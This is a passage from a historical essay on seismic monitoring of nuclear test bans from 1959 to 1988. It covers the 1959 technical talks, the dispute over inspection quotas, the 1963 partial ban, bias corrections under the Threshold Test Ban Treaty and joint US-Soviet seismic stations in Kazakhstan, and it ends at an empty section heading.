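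The government kept Latter's paper secret until December 1959, partly for fear of teaching Moscow how to cheat. The secrecy distorted the American debate. Critics of a ban argued in public about the Hardtack data, though many of them worried more about cavities, and supporters could not answer the cavity objection because nobody was allowed to state it publicly. In a top-secret note to his successor as science adviser in mid-1959 (*Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*), Killian proposed raising the "Latter Hole" in the talks, which he still thought worth continuing.

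British scientists exploded small charges of TNT in cavities that year, with results that tended to support Latter. The Americans began a larger series of chemical explosions, Project Cowboy, on 17 December 1959. It confirmed that a cavity muffles the signal, though by a factor lower than 300. Engineers concluded that they could hollow out a cavity large enough for a nuclear weapon by dissolving the salt in a salt deposit. But when Vela's managers planned a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, they expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though, unlike a violator, they did not have to hide the work.

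### Technical Working Group II

The Soviet government dropped its refusal to consider the Hardtack data in November 1959, after Wadsworth announced that he would otherwise present the data on his own. Tsarapkin proposed a working group of scientists to draft criteria for sending inspectors, and agreed that it could examine the new data for that purpose. The diplomats then took three weeks to agree on the group's terms of reference. The scientists were to start from "the discussions and the conclusions" of 1958, but also to consider "all data and studies relevant to the detection and identification of seismic events". The Soviet delegation took this to mean that the 1958 conclusions stood, while the American delegation thought new data could overturn them.

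The group, known as Technical Working Group II, held 21 meetings between 25 November and 18 December. Fisk and Yevgeni Fedorov again led the two main delegations. Washington had instructed Fisk to update the estimates of what the network could do. Fedorov objected that any estimate would be guesswork until the network was running. He was right about the uncertainty, but waiting would have required governments to sign a treaty based on figures that one of them no longer believed. The day before the group met, Secretary of State Christian Herter told reporters that the United States could hardly accept a comprehensive ban if its scientists judged the instruments inadequate. Fedorov therefore had reason to expect that a technical concession would weaken the case for a treaty.

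The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with a seismograph named after its designer, Hugo Benioff. Soviet scientists said that it distorted signals and differed from the model specified in 1958, and that its records were therefore irrelevant to the network. In the second week the delegations discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report described different instruments. Each side had believed that the experts recommended something like its own instrument. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the report and installed it in Oklahoma on 9 December, beside one like those used for Hardtack. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading showed the first motion much less clearly. The Soviet delegation maintained its objection. One earthquake was limited evidence, but it answered the point in dispute,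 and Fedorov's scientists offered no comparable test.

Seismic waves travel more slowly in a layer several hundred kilometres below the Earth's surface. This layer spreads out the waves that would otherwise surface roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, so stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals or none. The seismologist Yuri Riznichenko wanted to exclude those stations, along with two in California that had given very low readings. Excluding them raised Blanca's average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney wanted to use all the data, and the American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko was right that the weakness was systematic and needed a correction, but he didn't work out the correction before removing the stations. Because their readings were mostly low, removing them was bound to raise the average.

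**The two formulas.** From the magnitudes of five American explosions, each side derived a rule for converting yield to magnitude. The American version was

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet version, which left out the smaller explosions and used some recalculated magnitudes, was

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

M is again the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The last column of the table uses M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, a 1981 formula for the Nevada site, which Richards and Zavales cite.

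| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada formula, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The 1959 formulas nearly agree for large explosions and would give the same result at about 45 kt. They differ most for small explosions, where there were the least data. The Americans had relied partly on an explosion of only 72 tons to work out how magnitude grows with yield.

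The gap mattered because small earthquakes are common. The experts of 1958 had assumed that 10,000 earthquakes a year produced signals at least as large as that of a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000. The difference between the formulas explains only part of this disagreement. Earthquakes become ten times as common with each unit down the magnitude scale, so a difference of 0.55 should multiply the count by about 3.5, yet the American figure was more than eight times the Soviet one. The delegations must also have disagreed about how many earthquakes of a given magnitude there were. They certainly disagreed about how to measure magnitude, since seismologists used three scales that did not quite coincide and had no settled way of converting between them.

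Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress the following April that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Extending them to the Soviet Union introduced more uncertainty than the whole Hardtack correction. He thought Americans had probably made too much of the new magnitudes.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory of decoupling in the second week. Bethe, a well-known supporter of a ban, had to admit that his 1958 calculations were wrong. He later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the argument implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. Soviet scientists first replied that a cavity would not affect the seismic signal, or might even strengthen it. Fedorov asked whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller, had come to help achieve a test ban or to prevent one. According to Jacobson and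 Stein, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the calculations as theory but said that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. Barth, working from the verbatim records, describes only a rejection. Both accounts may be accurate, because the delegations also met informally.

The scientists were supposed to produce criteria for inspection that diplomats could use. The Soviet draft treated an event as an earthquake if it lay deeper than anyone could drill or under a densely populated area. The Americans replied that the draft's technical criteria would have classified the Logan and Blanca nuclear explosions as earthquakes. Under the American draft, most recorded events would have remained open to inspection, which Fedorov said turned the principle of selection "topsy turvy". The Americans agreed that most events would remain open, but said they did not know enough to exclude more.

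The scientists agreed on a list of possible improvements in instruments and methods and attached three separate statements on everything else. In January 1960, officials in Washington began drafting a limit expressed in seismic magnitude instead of kilotons. The draft in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) presents this as a way to avoid the disagreement over yields.

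### What later measurements showed

Both delegations were wrong about the number of earthquakes. Seismologists now count about 7,500 a year of magnitude 4 or more. Later formulas for Nevada give a 1 kt explosion a magnitude between 3.9 and 4.05, which implies that roughly 7,000 to 9,000 earthquakes a year are at least as large. The American figure of 25,000 was about three times too high, and the final Soviet figure of 3,000 was less than half the true number. The 1958 estimate of 10,000, based on a single explosion, and the 7,400 that the Soviet scientists had abandoned were both closer.

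The American forecasts for larger explosions were much further off. Romney told Congress in January 1959 to expect 100 to 500 unidentifiable 5 kt events a year in the Soviet Union and China, but the true number proved to be about zero. (Jacobson and Stein give his upper figure as 600.) Richards and Zavales trace the error to several assumptions. Romney thought there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, nearly three times the modern count. His formula also gave a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, but at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, it would be about 5.0. At that higher magnitude, there are only a quarter as many earthquakes to confuse with the explosion. Correcting both figures reduces his range to roughly 10 to 50 events.

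Better detection and identification removed the rest. Romney had expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but designers later predicted that a sparser network would reach 3 to 3.5. In 1959 almost everyone was trying to identify explosions from P-waves alone, without comparing them with surface waves.

The corrections came too late to help the negotiators of 1959. Estimates of Soviet earthquakes still relied on records from 1932 and 1936. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (March 1962) records that American and British officials expected Western stations to detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union, down to magnitude 4.75 or slightly less. Within months, Vela's researchers had reduced the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40, and of those above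 4.0 from 600 to 170. Some of their other findings made verification look harder. An explosion in loose sediment, for example, sent out a signal only a seventh as strong as one in Nevada's volcanic rock, though it would probably leave a visible crater.

### Did the scientists follow their governments?

Barth concludes that each scientist's position at the 1959 talks matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. For example, no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph, and no American criticised it. Yet Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American terms of reference contained no instruction to emphasise disagreement.

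On the Soviet side, the absence of an order from the record is weak evidence that none was given, because a delegate would be unlikely to read out his private instructions in a recorded session. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that the scientists could not accept any finding that made the network look weaker or called for more inspections. The Soviet earthquake count fell from 7,400 to 3,000 during the talks, which fits that inference but does not prove it.

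The pattern was also less complete than Barth suggests. The British delegation sided with the Americans on most points but not on magnitudes or the number of earthquakes, though this exception may also have been partly political, since the British government was keen on a ban. On decoupling, Bethe argued against his own political hopes, and the Soviet scientists apparently conceded the theory against their government's interest. Anyone with the training could check the decoupling calculations on paper. But the magnitude readings were so scattered that a competent seismologist could defend a wide range of answers, and each delegation chose the end that suited its government.

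The Americans had their own reasons to lean towards pessimism. After 1958 they believed that they could add nothing to an agreed text after signing it, and Fisk told the diplomats that they had been "as careful and as conservative as we could". Some also held firm views on policy. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists a telegram of December 1959 in which Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, reported that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. But many of his colleagues came to think that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as the Soviet side had maintained.

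## Inspection quotas and the partial ban, 1960 to 1963

On 11 February 1960, the American delegation in Geneva proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stop all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space up to whatever height they could monitor, and underground tests of seismic magnitude 4.75 or more. Smaller underground tests would stay legal while the three countries did joint research to lower the threshold. American experts thought an explosion in Nevada would have to be about 20 kt to reach magnitude 4.75.

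In December 1958, Washington had asked to inspect every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kt or more. It now wanted to inspect 30 percent of the unidentified events above the threshold, with each side choosing which events on the other's territory to visit. American officials expected about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow had already suggested a fixed annual quota, but it wanted governments to set the number by political agreement rather than derive it from a count of earthquakes.

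On 19 March Semyon Tsarapkin accepted the threshold and the joint research, provided that nobody tested below the threshold while the research lasted. The parties would have no reliable way to check this. Tsarapkin did not say how many inspections Moscow would allow.

Neither government realised how unevenly the limit would have applied. By the later formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt at the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later tested. A hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, in Soviet Central Asia. They reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear explosion in Nevada. Albert Latter did not believe the report because it lacked confirming details.

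The number of inspections also depended on the number of control posts. At congressional hearings in 1960, Richard Latter of RAND estimated how many Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 would go unidentified with different networks. Jacobson and Stein report his figures.

| Control posts | Unidentified Soviet events a year | Inspections at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in the Soviet Union, others only in the United States and Britain | 53 | 16 |
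| Worldwide network recommended in 1958 | 28 | 8 |
| 25 in the Soviet Union, others only in the United States and Britain | 20 | 6 |

By these estimates, four more posts on Soviet territory would have made ten inspections a year unnecessary. The American negotiators kept using higher figures. At the same hearings, some members of Congress heard how difficult an inspection would be and concluded that it had almost no chance of finding a violation.

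In May 1960 scientists from the three countries met in Geneva to plan the joint research, and the Soviet delegation presented its programme on 14 May. Two days later a summit in Paris collapsed because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that his government saw no need for research on Soviet territory, and the Soviet scientists had to withdraw the plans they had just presented.

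### The end of the moratorium

The three powers had refrained from testing since late 1958, although no treaty required it. Eisenhower declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume but would announce any test first. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, his negotiators kept the 4.75 threshold and the request for 20 inspections a year. By then Moscow was offering three. It also wanted a council to run the control organisation instead of the single administrator it had earlier accepted. According to the State Department, the council would have had one Soviet, one Western and one neutral member, and could have acted only if all three agreed.

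On 28 August 1961 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, offered to drop the threshold and ban all underground tests if the Soviet Union would accept more posts or more inspections. Within days, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. Its new series included the largest bomb ever exploded, which American officials estimated at 58 megatons. A panel under Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviets had done much of the research for the series during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September, and afterwards the Western governments rejected every proposal for an unverified halt to underground tests.

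The Soviet Union carried out its first underground test, of magnitude about 4.8, on 11 October 1961. Six stations of the new standardised network and one in Sweden recorded it, and analysts apparently identified it as nuclear, but few people heard of it. On 2 February 1962 the Soviet Union carried out a larger underground test, which the Atomic Energy Commission announced the same day. Supporters of a ban thought this was the first Soviet underground test and welcomed its rapid identification.

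### What Gnome and Vela changed

The Gnome explosion of December 1961 supported both sides of the argument. The 3 kt device produced significantly stronger signals than the 5 kt Logan test had in 1958, although American scientists had expected signals from salt to be about two and a half times weaker than those from Nevada's volcanic rock. This gave Washington its first clear evidence that the relation between magnitude and yield could vary greatly by region, and it suggested that some small explosions would be easier to detect than anyone had thought.

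Analysts placed Gnome more than 100 kilometres too deep and also misjudged its position. In February 1960 Tsarapkin had proposed that inspectors could search only 200 square kilometres around an event's estimated location and could not visit any event deeper than 60 kilometres. Gnome would have escaped inspection under either rule. The American delegation objected that the area was too small, but it accepted the depth limit and still included it in its own proposals in 1963. Analysts had little of the regional data they needed to correct such errors for Soviet events. In March 1962 American and British experts told the State Department that stations outside the Soviet Union could locate an event there to within 10 to 20 kilometres, which corresponds to a circle of roughly 300 to 1,250 square kilometres.

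Project Vela's findings were more encouraging. In 1962 its researchers expected that, of the roughly 40 shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 each year, only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. They also found that the signal-to-noise ratio of a seismometer in a deep borehole was five to ten times that of one at the surface. In May, stations in several parts of the world recorded a French underground test of 30 to 50 kt in the Sahara.

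American officials presented these results differently from those of 1959. Jacobson and Stein write that after Technical Working Group II, policy-makers in Washington seriously doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a setting. Officials sent American scientists to brief delegates informally in Geneva instead of proposing another joint study. Talks had resumed there in March 1962 in a committee of eighteen nations, eight of which belonged to neither bloc. Delegates from these eight were sceptical at first, but the briefings gradually won their confidence.

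In April these eight nations had suggested relying on national seismic stations and an international commission of scientists, whom a government "could invite" to the site of a doubtful event. An earlier draft had stated the obligation to accept inspectors more clearly, but the Indian ambassador, Arthur Lall, had insisted on vaguer wording. Western delegates claimed that the text made inspections compulsory, Soviet delegates claimed that it made them voluntary, and the eight nations refused to explain it.

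On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties. The first banned all tests, with no threshold, and required inspections whose number the parties would settle later. It relied mainly on stations that each country would staff itself. The second banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspectors or international organisation. Moscow rejected the first because it required inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests.

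### Sealed stations

In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a new kind of station, an automatic seismometer in a sealed case on the territory of the country under observation. They made the proposal in London at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. The seal was meant to reveal tampering, and no foreign staff would have to live at the station. Journalists and diplomats called these stations "black boxes".

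Under the American version, described in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963), the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would build the stations to agreed specifications. Foreign and international staff would collect the sealed recordings and check the instruments up to eight times a year. An identical recorder outside the sealed station would make a second copy, which the host country would send in about once a week. Analysts would get this copy quickly and could later compare it with the sealed one.

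Khrushchev adopted the idea and suggested three sites. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that none of the Americans at the Pugwash meeting had been a seismologist or had spoken for the government. He mainly objected that all three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect events, but to identify earthquakes he wanted stations close to where they happened, such as around Kamchatka and Tashkent. Stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might replace some of those on Soviet territory. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three sites.

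### Seven or three

From early 1963 the American and Soviet governments disagreed over whether there should be seven or three automatic stations, and whether there should be seven or three inspections a year. They discussed the number of stations in private talks in January, where they exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise. American officials thought seven stations in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three and ended the talks on 31 January. The dispute over inspections had begun earlier and was harder to settle.

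| Date | Inspections a year the United States asked for | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Mid-1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 requested earlier | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | None |

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also treated the two disputes separately in a joint letter to Khrushchev (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They called the difference over stations "fairly narrow" and the difference over inspections "real and substantial".

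Khrushchev believed that Washington had already offered what he was now accepting. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. Kuznetsov later said that Dean had offered three inspections and three automatic stations. Dean (1963) denied both claims in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He wrote that he had asked for eight to ten inspections and a similar number of staffed stations, and that he had no authority to discuss automatic ones. He also reported Kuznetsov as saying that Dean had earlier spoken only of a "small" number. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the official records, the two men met without an interpreter, and Dean said that only two of the inspections had to be in areas with few earthquakes. Kuznetsov may have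 taken that "two" for the whole quota. Dean's version is probably right, because his aide confirmed the higher figures, but Khrushchev had reason to feel that Washington had gone back on an offer.

Dean also told Kuznetsov that a quota of three would be worth less than it seemed, because an inspecting government would never want to use its last visit. Once it did, a violator could test without risk until the end of the year. He thought two or three inspections would in practice amount to one.

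At the meeting in Geneva on 13 March, the American delegate, C. C. Stelle, explained what his government meant by an inspection. A team of 20 to 28, including fourteen experts from the opposing side, could fly low over an area of up to 500 square kilometres, search the ground and drill. The host country could exclude a sensitive defence installation. The inspecting side could then inspect the rest of the area, or cancel the visit without having it count against its quota. Only abuse of the right to exclude installations would be grounds for leaving the treaty. The United States wanted to settle these details before the final number of inspections, and Stelle quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question about the quota, "the number of what?" The Soviet Union wanted to agree on the number first.

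Suppose, for illustration, that 12 events in a year remain unidentified and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors choose events at random and never miss a test at a site they visit. A quota of seven inspections would catch the test with probability 7/12, or 58 percent, and a quota of three with probability 3/12, or 25 percent. If two of the 12 events are tests, seven inspections would miss both with probability (5/12) × (4/11), or about 15 percent, and so catch at least one about 85 percent of the time. Three inspections would miss both with probability (9/12) × (8/11), or about 55 percent, and catch at least one about 45 percent of the time.

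Both simplifications affect these odds. Western governments intended to use their own intelligence to choose which events to visit, which would raise the chances of catching a test under either quota. But real inspectors could easily miss a small pocket of debris in an area of 500 square kilometres. If they found evidence at only one in ten of the test sites they visited, seven inspections would catch a single test about 6 percent of the time, and three would catch it about 2.5 percent of the time. The quality of each inspection could therefore matter more than the difference between seven and three. Seismologists also could not say whether a 25 percent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government.

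### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also demanding a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to seek a comprehensive ban but to settle for a partial one. When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev said that he would no longer allow even two or three inspections. The Americans had brought the seismologist Frank Press, but Soviet officials said that Soviet seismologists were out of town or unavailable. The negotiators then took up the August 1962 draft of a partial ban and initialled a treaty on 25 July.

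The treaty has no verification clauses because each government expected to check it from outside the other's territory. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, had told senators in 1962 that outside instruments could detect all but small tests in the atmosphere, and that underwater tests were also reasonably easy to detect. Tests at some altitudes in space were harder to detect, but inspection on Soviet territory would help only modestly. The treaty allows underground tests only if they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the testing state. The Western drafters wanted this limit to stop a government from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it underground.

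Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and thought that he could not get it without the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They asked for four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better monitoring of foreign tests

Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the Chiefs' support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

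### Why underground tests stayed out

American officials said that inadequate monitoring had kept underground tests out of the treaty. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*, Rusk called the need for inspections a scientific and technical problem. As evidence, he pointed out that Washington would accept an atmospheric ban without inspections. The treaty is consistent with this explanation, since it bans the tests that governments thought they could monitor from outside the testing country.

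But monitoring was closer to adequate than officials believed. In June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks, seismologists published early evidence that surface waves could distinguish earthquakes from explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring level Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. They cite a later study of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, which identified 90 percent as earthquakes by their depth or location at sea, and the rest by the size of their surface waves.

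Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that neither seven nor three came from a technical expert, and that each number expressed how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The negotiating record largely supports this. Dean explained that the earlier request for 12 to 20 inspections came from a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events, applied to 60 to 100 events a year. That calculation used seismic estimates, but somebody had to choose the ratio. The same rule applied to Vela's 10 to 15 events gives two or three inspections, which was Khrushchev's offer. His offer may still have been too low, because Vela's figure left out events below magnitude 4.75, which a comprehensive ban would also have covered. Washington did not get to seven by applying the rule again, and Stelle described that number as "a forward move to meet the Soviet position".

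Even if Moscow had agreed to seven inspections, opposition in the Senate would have been an obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported that congressional hearings in March had shown considerable progress in detection since 1961. Carl Romney testified that the proposed system could detect most tests down to 1 kt in granite, but that decoupling could weaken the signals by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have supported a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections Moscow might have accepted. The Chiefs' first safeguard, an extensive programme of underground tests, suggests the same, since a comprehensive ban would have prohibited those tests however well it was monitored.

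The Soviet fear of spying was real. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none. One reason he gave, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles". The American offer to exclude defence installations addressed part of this fear, but the Soviet delegation had not responded to the inspection arrangements by mid-March 1963. Kennedy suspected another motive. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*, he said that Khrushchev had taken offence at the misunderstanding with Dean, but that Khrushchev's real problem was China's opposition to a ban.

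The limits of monitoring explain why the governments could agree first to ban tests in the other environments, but not why they failed to compromise between three inspections and seven. In September 1962 the Mexican delegate in Geneva, Luis Padilla Nervo, said that inspection was only the apparent cause of the deadlock, and pointed to domestic politics, prestige and the hope of gaining a military lead through more tests. The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute in Washington, similarly holds that pressure for testing on both sides shaped the treaty. A comprehensive ban would have required both governments to agree on a quota and give up underground tests, and in the summer of 1963 neither the Joint Chiefs nor Khrushchev was ready to accept the terms the other side needed.

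## Joint measurement of explosions, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, which the partial ban of 1963 had left legal. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the two leaders could not reach an agreement on strategic arms that summer and wanted another success to announce.

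Political leaders, not seismologists, chose the limit of 150 kt. The head of the American disarmament agency had recommended 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt when he arrived in Moscow. Overnight his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, learned that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150 kt, and he raised the figure before the Soviet side had answered. Stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons work. It still removed a Soviet advantage, because Soviet engineers could set off large explosions at an isolated site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, while large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas.

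The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, to leave time for a matching treaty on explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The United States used the interval to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), each government relied on its own national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's. A protocol added an exchange of data. Each side would test only at named sites, describe their geology, and disclose the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct area. But the exchange would begin only when both countries ratified the treaty. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a comprehensive ban, and senators later withheld approval partly because they doubted American estimates of Soviet yields. The delay held up the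 data that would have improved those estimates, and the governments did not exchange them until June 1988.

Another weakness, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, was that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other disclosed. A state that understated its yields would make all its later tests look smaller, so many experts doubted that the figures would be very useful.

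### The difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan

American analysts had no Soviet explosion of known yield to work from. They used a formula based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where P-waves lose more of their strength than in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales cite two later fits that show how much this matters. The first is the 1981 formula for Nevada's wet tuff, a water-soaked volcanic rock:

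m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The second, from 1992, is for Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose Soviet engineers fire a lawful 150 kt shot at Balapan. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets a logarithm of (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, which corresponds to roughly 470 kt, more than three times the true yield.

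A 150 kt explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of only 5.68, so the analyst has to subtract 0.40 from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. Seismologists call this difference between the sites the bias, and the subtraction a bias correction.

American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that the Nevada formula needed a correction for other test sites. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kt. They could also estimate the correction for Kazakhstan without Soviet help, because surface waves largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. When seismologists compared explosions with surface waves of equal size, the P-wave magnitudes of the Nevada tests were 0.3 to 0.4 lower than those of the Soviet tests.

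Even so, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt as soon as the limit took effect. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. In the illustration above, subtracting 0.20 instead of 0.40 would still give about 265 kt. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, but the smaller correction increased the risk of accusing a government that had kept to the limit.

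### The charge of "likely" violations

The Carter administration protested to Moscow in private. The Reagan administration then told Congress repeatedly that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. The seismic argument for a violation was that several explosions in Kazakhstan had larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt, and that the largest Soviet explosions there had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed.

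The first part depended entirely on the bias correction. The Office of Technology Assessment printed calculations by Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, and with surface waves included where available, the estimates ran from 140 to 161 kt and averaged 150 kt, roughly what one would expect from a state testing up to the limit. The growth in size resembled a pattern from the two years before the treaty, and Soviet engineers may simply have moved their larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites.

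Officials also based arguments on the remaining uncertainty in seismic estimates, which they put at a factor of two. By that measure, 95 percent of the estimates for a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. A Defense Department witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kt might therefore have been as large as 300 kt. The range was correct, but a 300 kt explosion had less than a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kt or less.

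A government planning to cheat would have to consider a whole series of tests. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 200 kt test has about one chance in five of being measured at 150 kt or less. The chance that five such tests would all be measured that low is less than one in 2,000. This calculation assumes that the errors are random and independent. A wrong bias correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, and averaging over more tests does not remove the error. The most useful thing the two governments could do was therefore to measure an explosion at the Soviet site and obtain a yield they both trusted.

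### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The first Americans to set up instruments near the Soviet site came from outside the government. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in the summer of 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint monitoring stations. Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, obtained his government's approval and signed an agreement with the group's chairman, Adrian DeWind, on 28 May.

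Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the group then raised about $1 million in three weeks. Seismologists from California, Nevada and Colorado opened the first station with Soviet colleagues on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. Americans worked at them in rotation, two at a time. The teams started with portable instruments on the surface and later put seismometers in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

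The teams recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. The American tests mattered for the argument over bias because a P-wave loses about as much strength from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction. Comparing these records with those of well-calibrated stations elsewhere showed how much strength waves lost beneath Kazakhstan. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. The teams also recorded chemical explosions of known size. One of 10 tons (0.01 kt) showed up clearly 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

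The stations could not record Soviet nuclear tests because, after Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987, a military officer flew in before each test to shut down and seal the instruments. Travel delays kept the instruments off about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the stations were meant to show that scientists could detect secret tests, and the Soviet government was now giving a private American group advance notice of the tests it announced.

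The American government was less welcoming to the Soviet seismologists. It said they could visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government would not allow that, so the seismologists had to leave after seven days. They chose the three Nevada sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

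The project had an open political purpose. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) described the project's aim as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. A participating scientist strongly suspected that the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for agreeing, but thought the experiments worthwhile anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts*. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project"), a later Russian account, credits private organisations with achieving what politicians could not.

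In 1963 the Soviet Union would accept only three automatic seismic stations on its territory. In the 1980s a multilateral group was still holding trials of data exchange, but American scientists were already living beside their instruments in Kazakhstan. The Kazakhstan project did not persuade the United States to stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with plans for about 20 stations.

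### A cable beside the bomb

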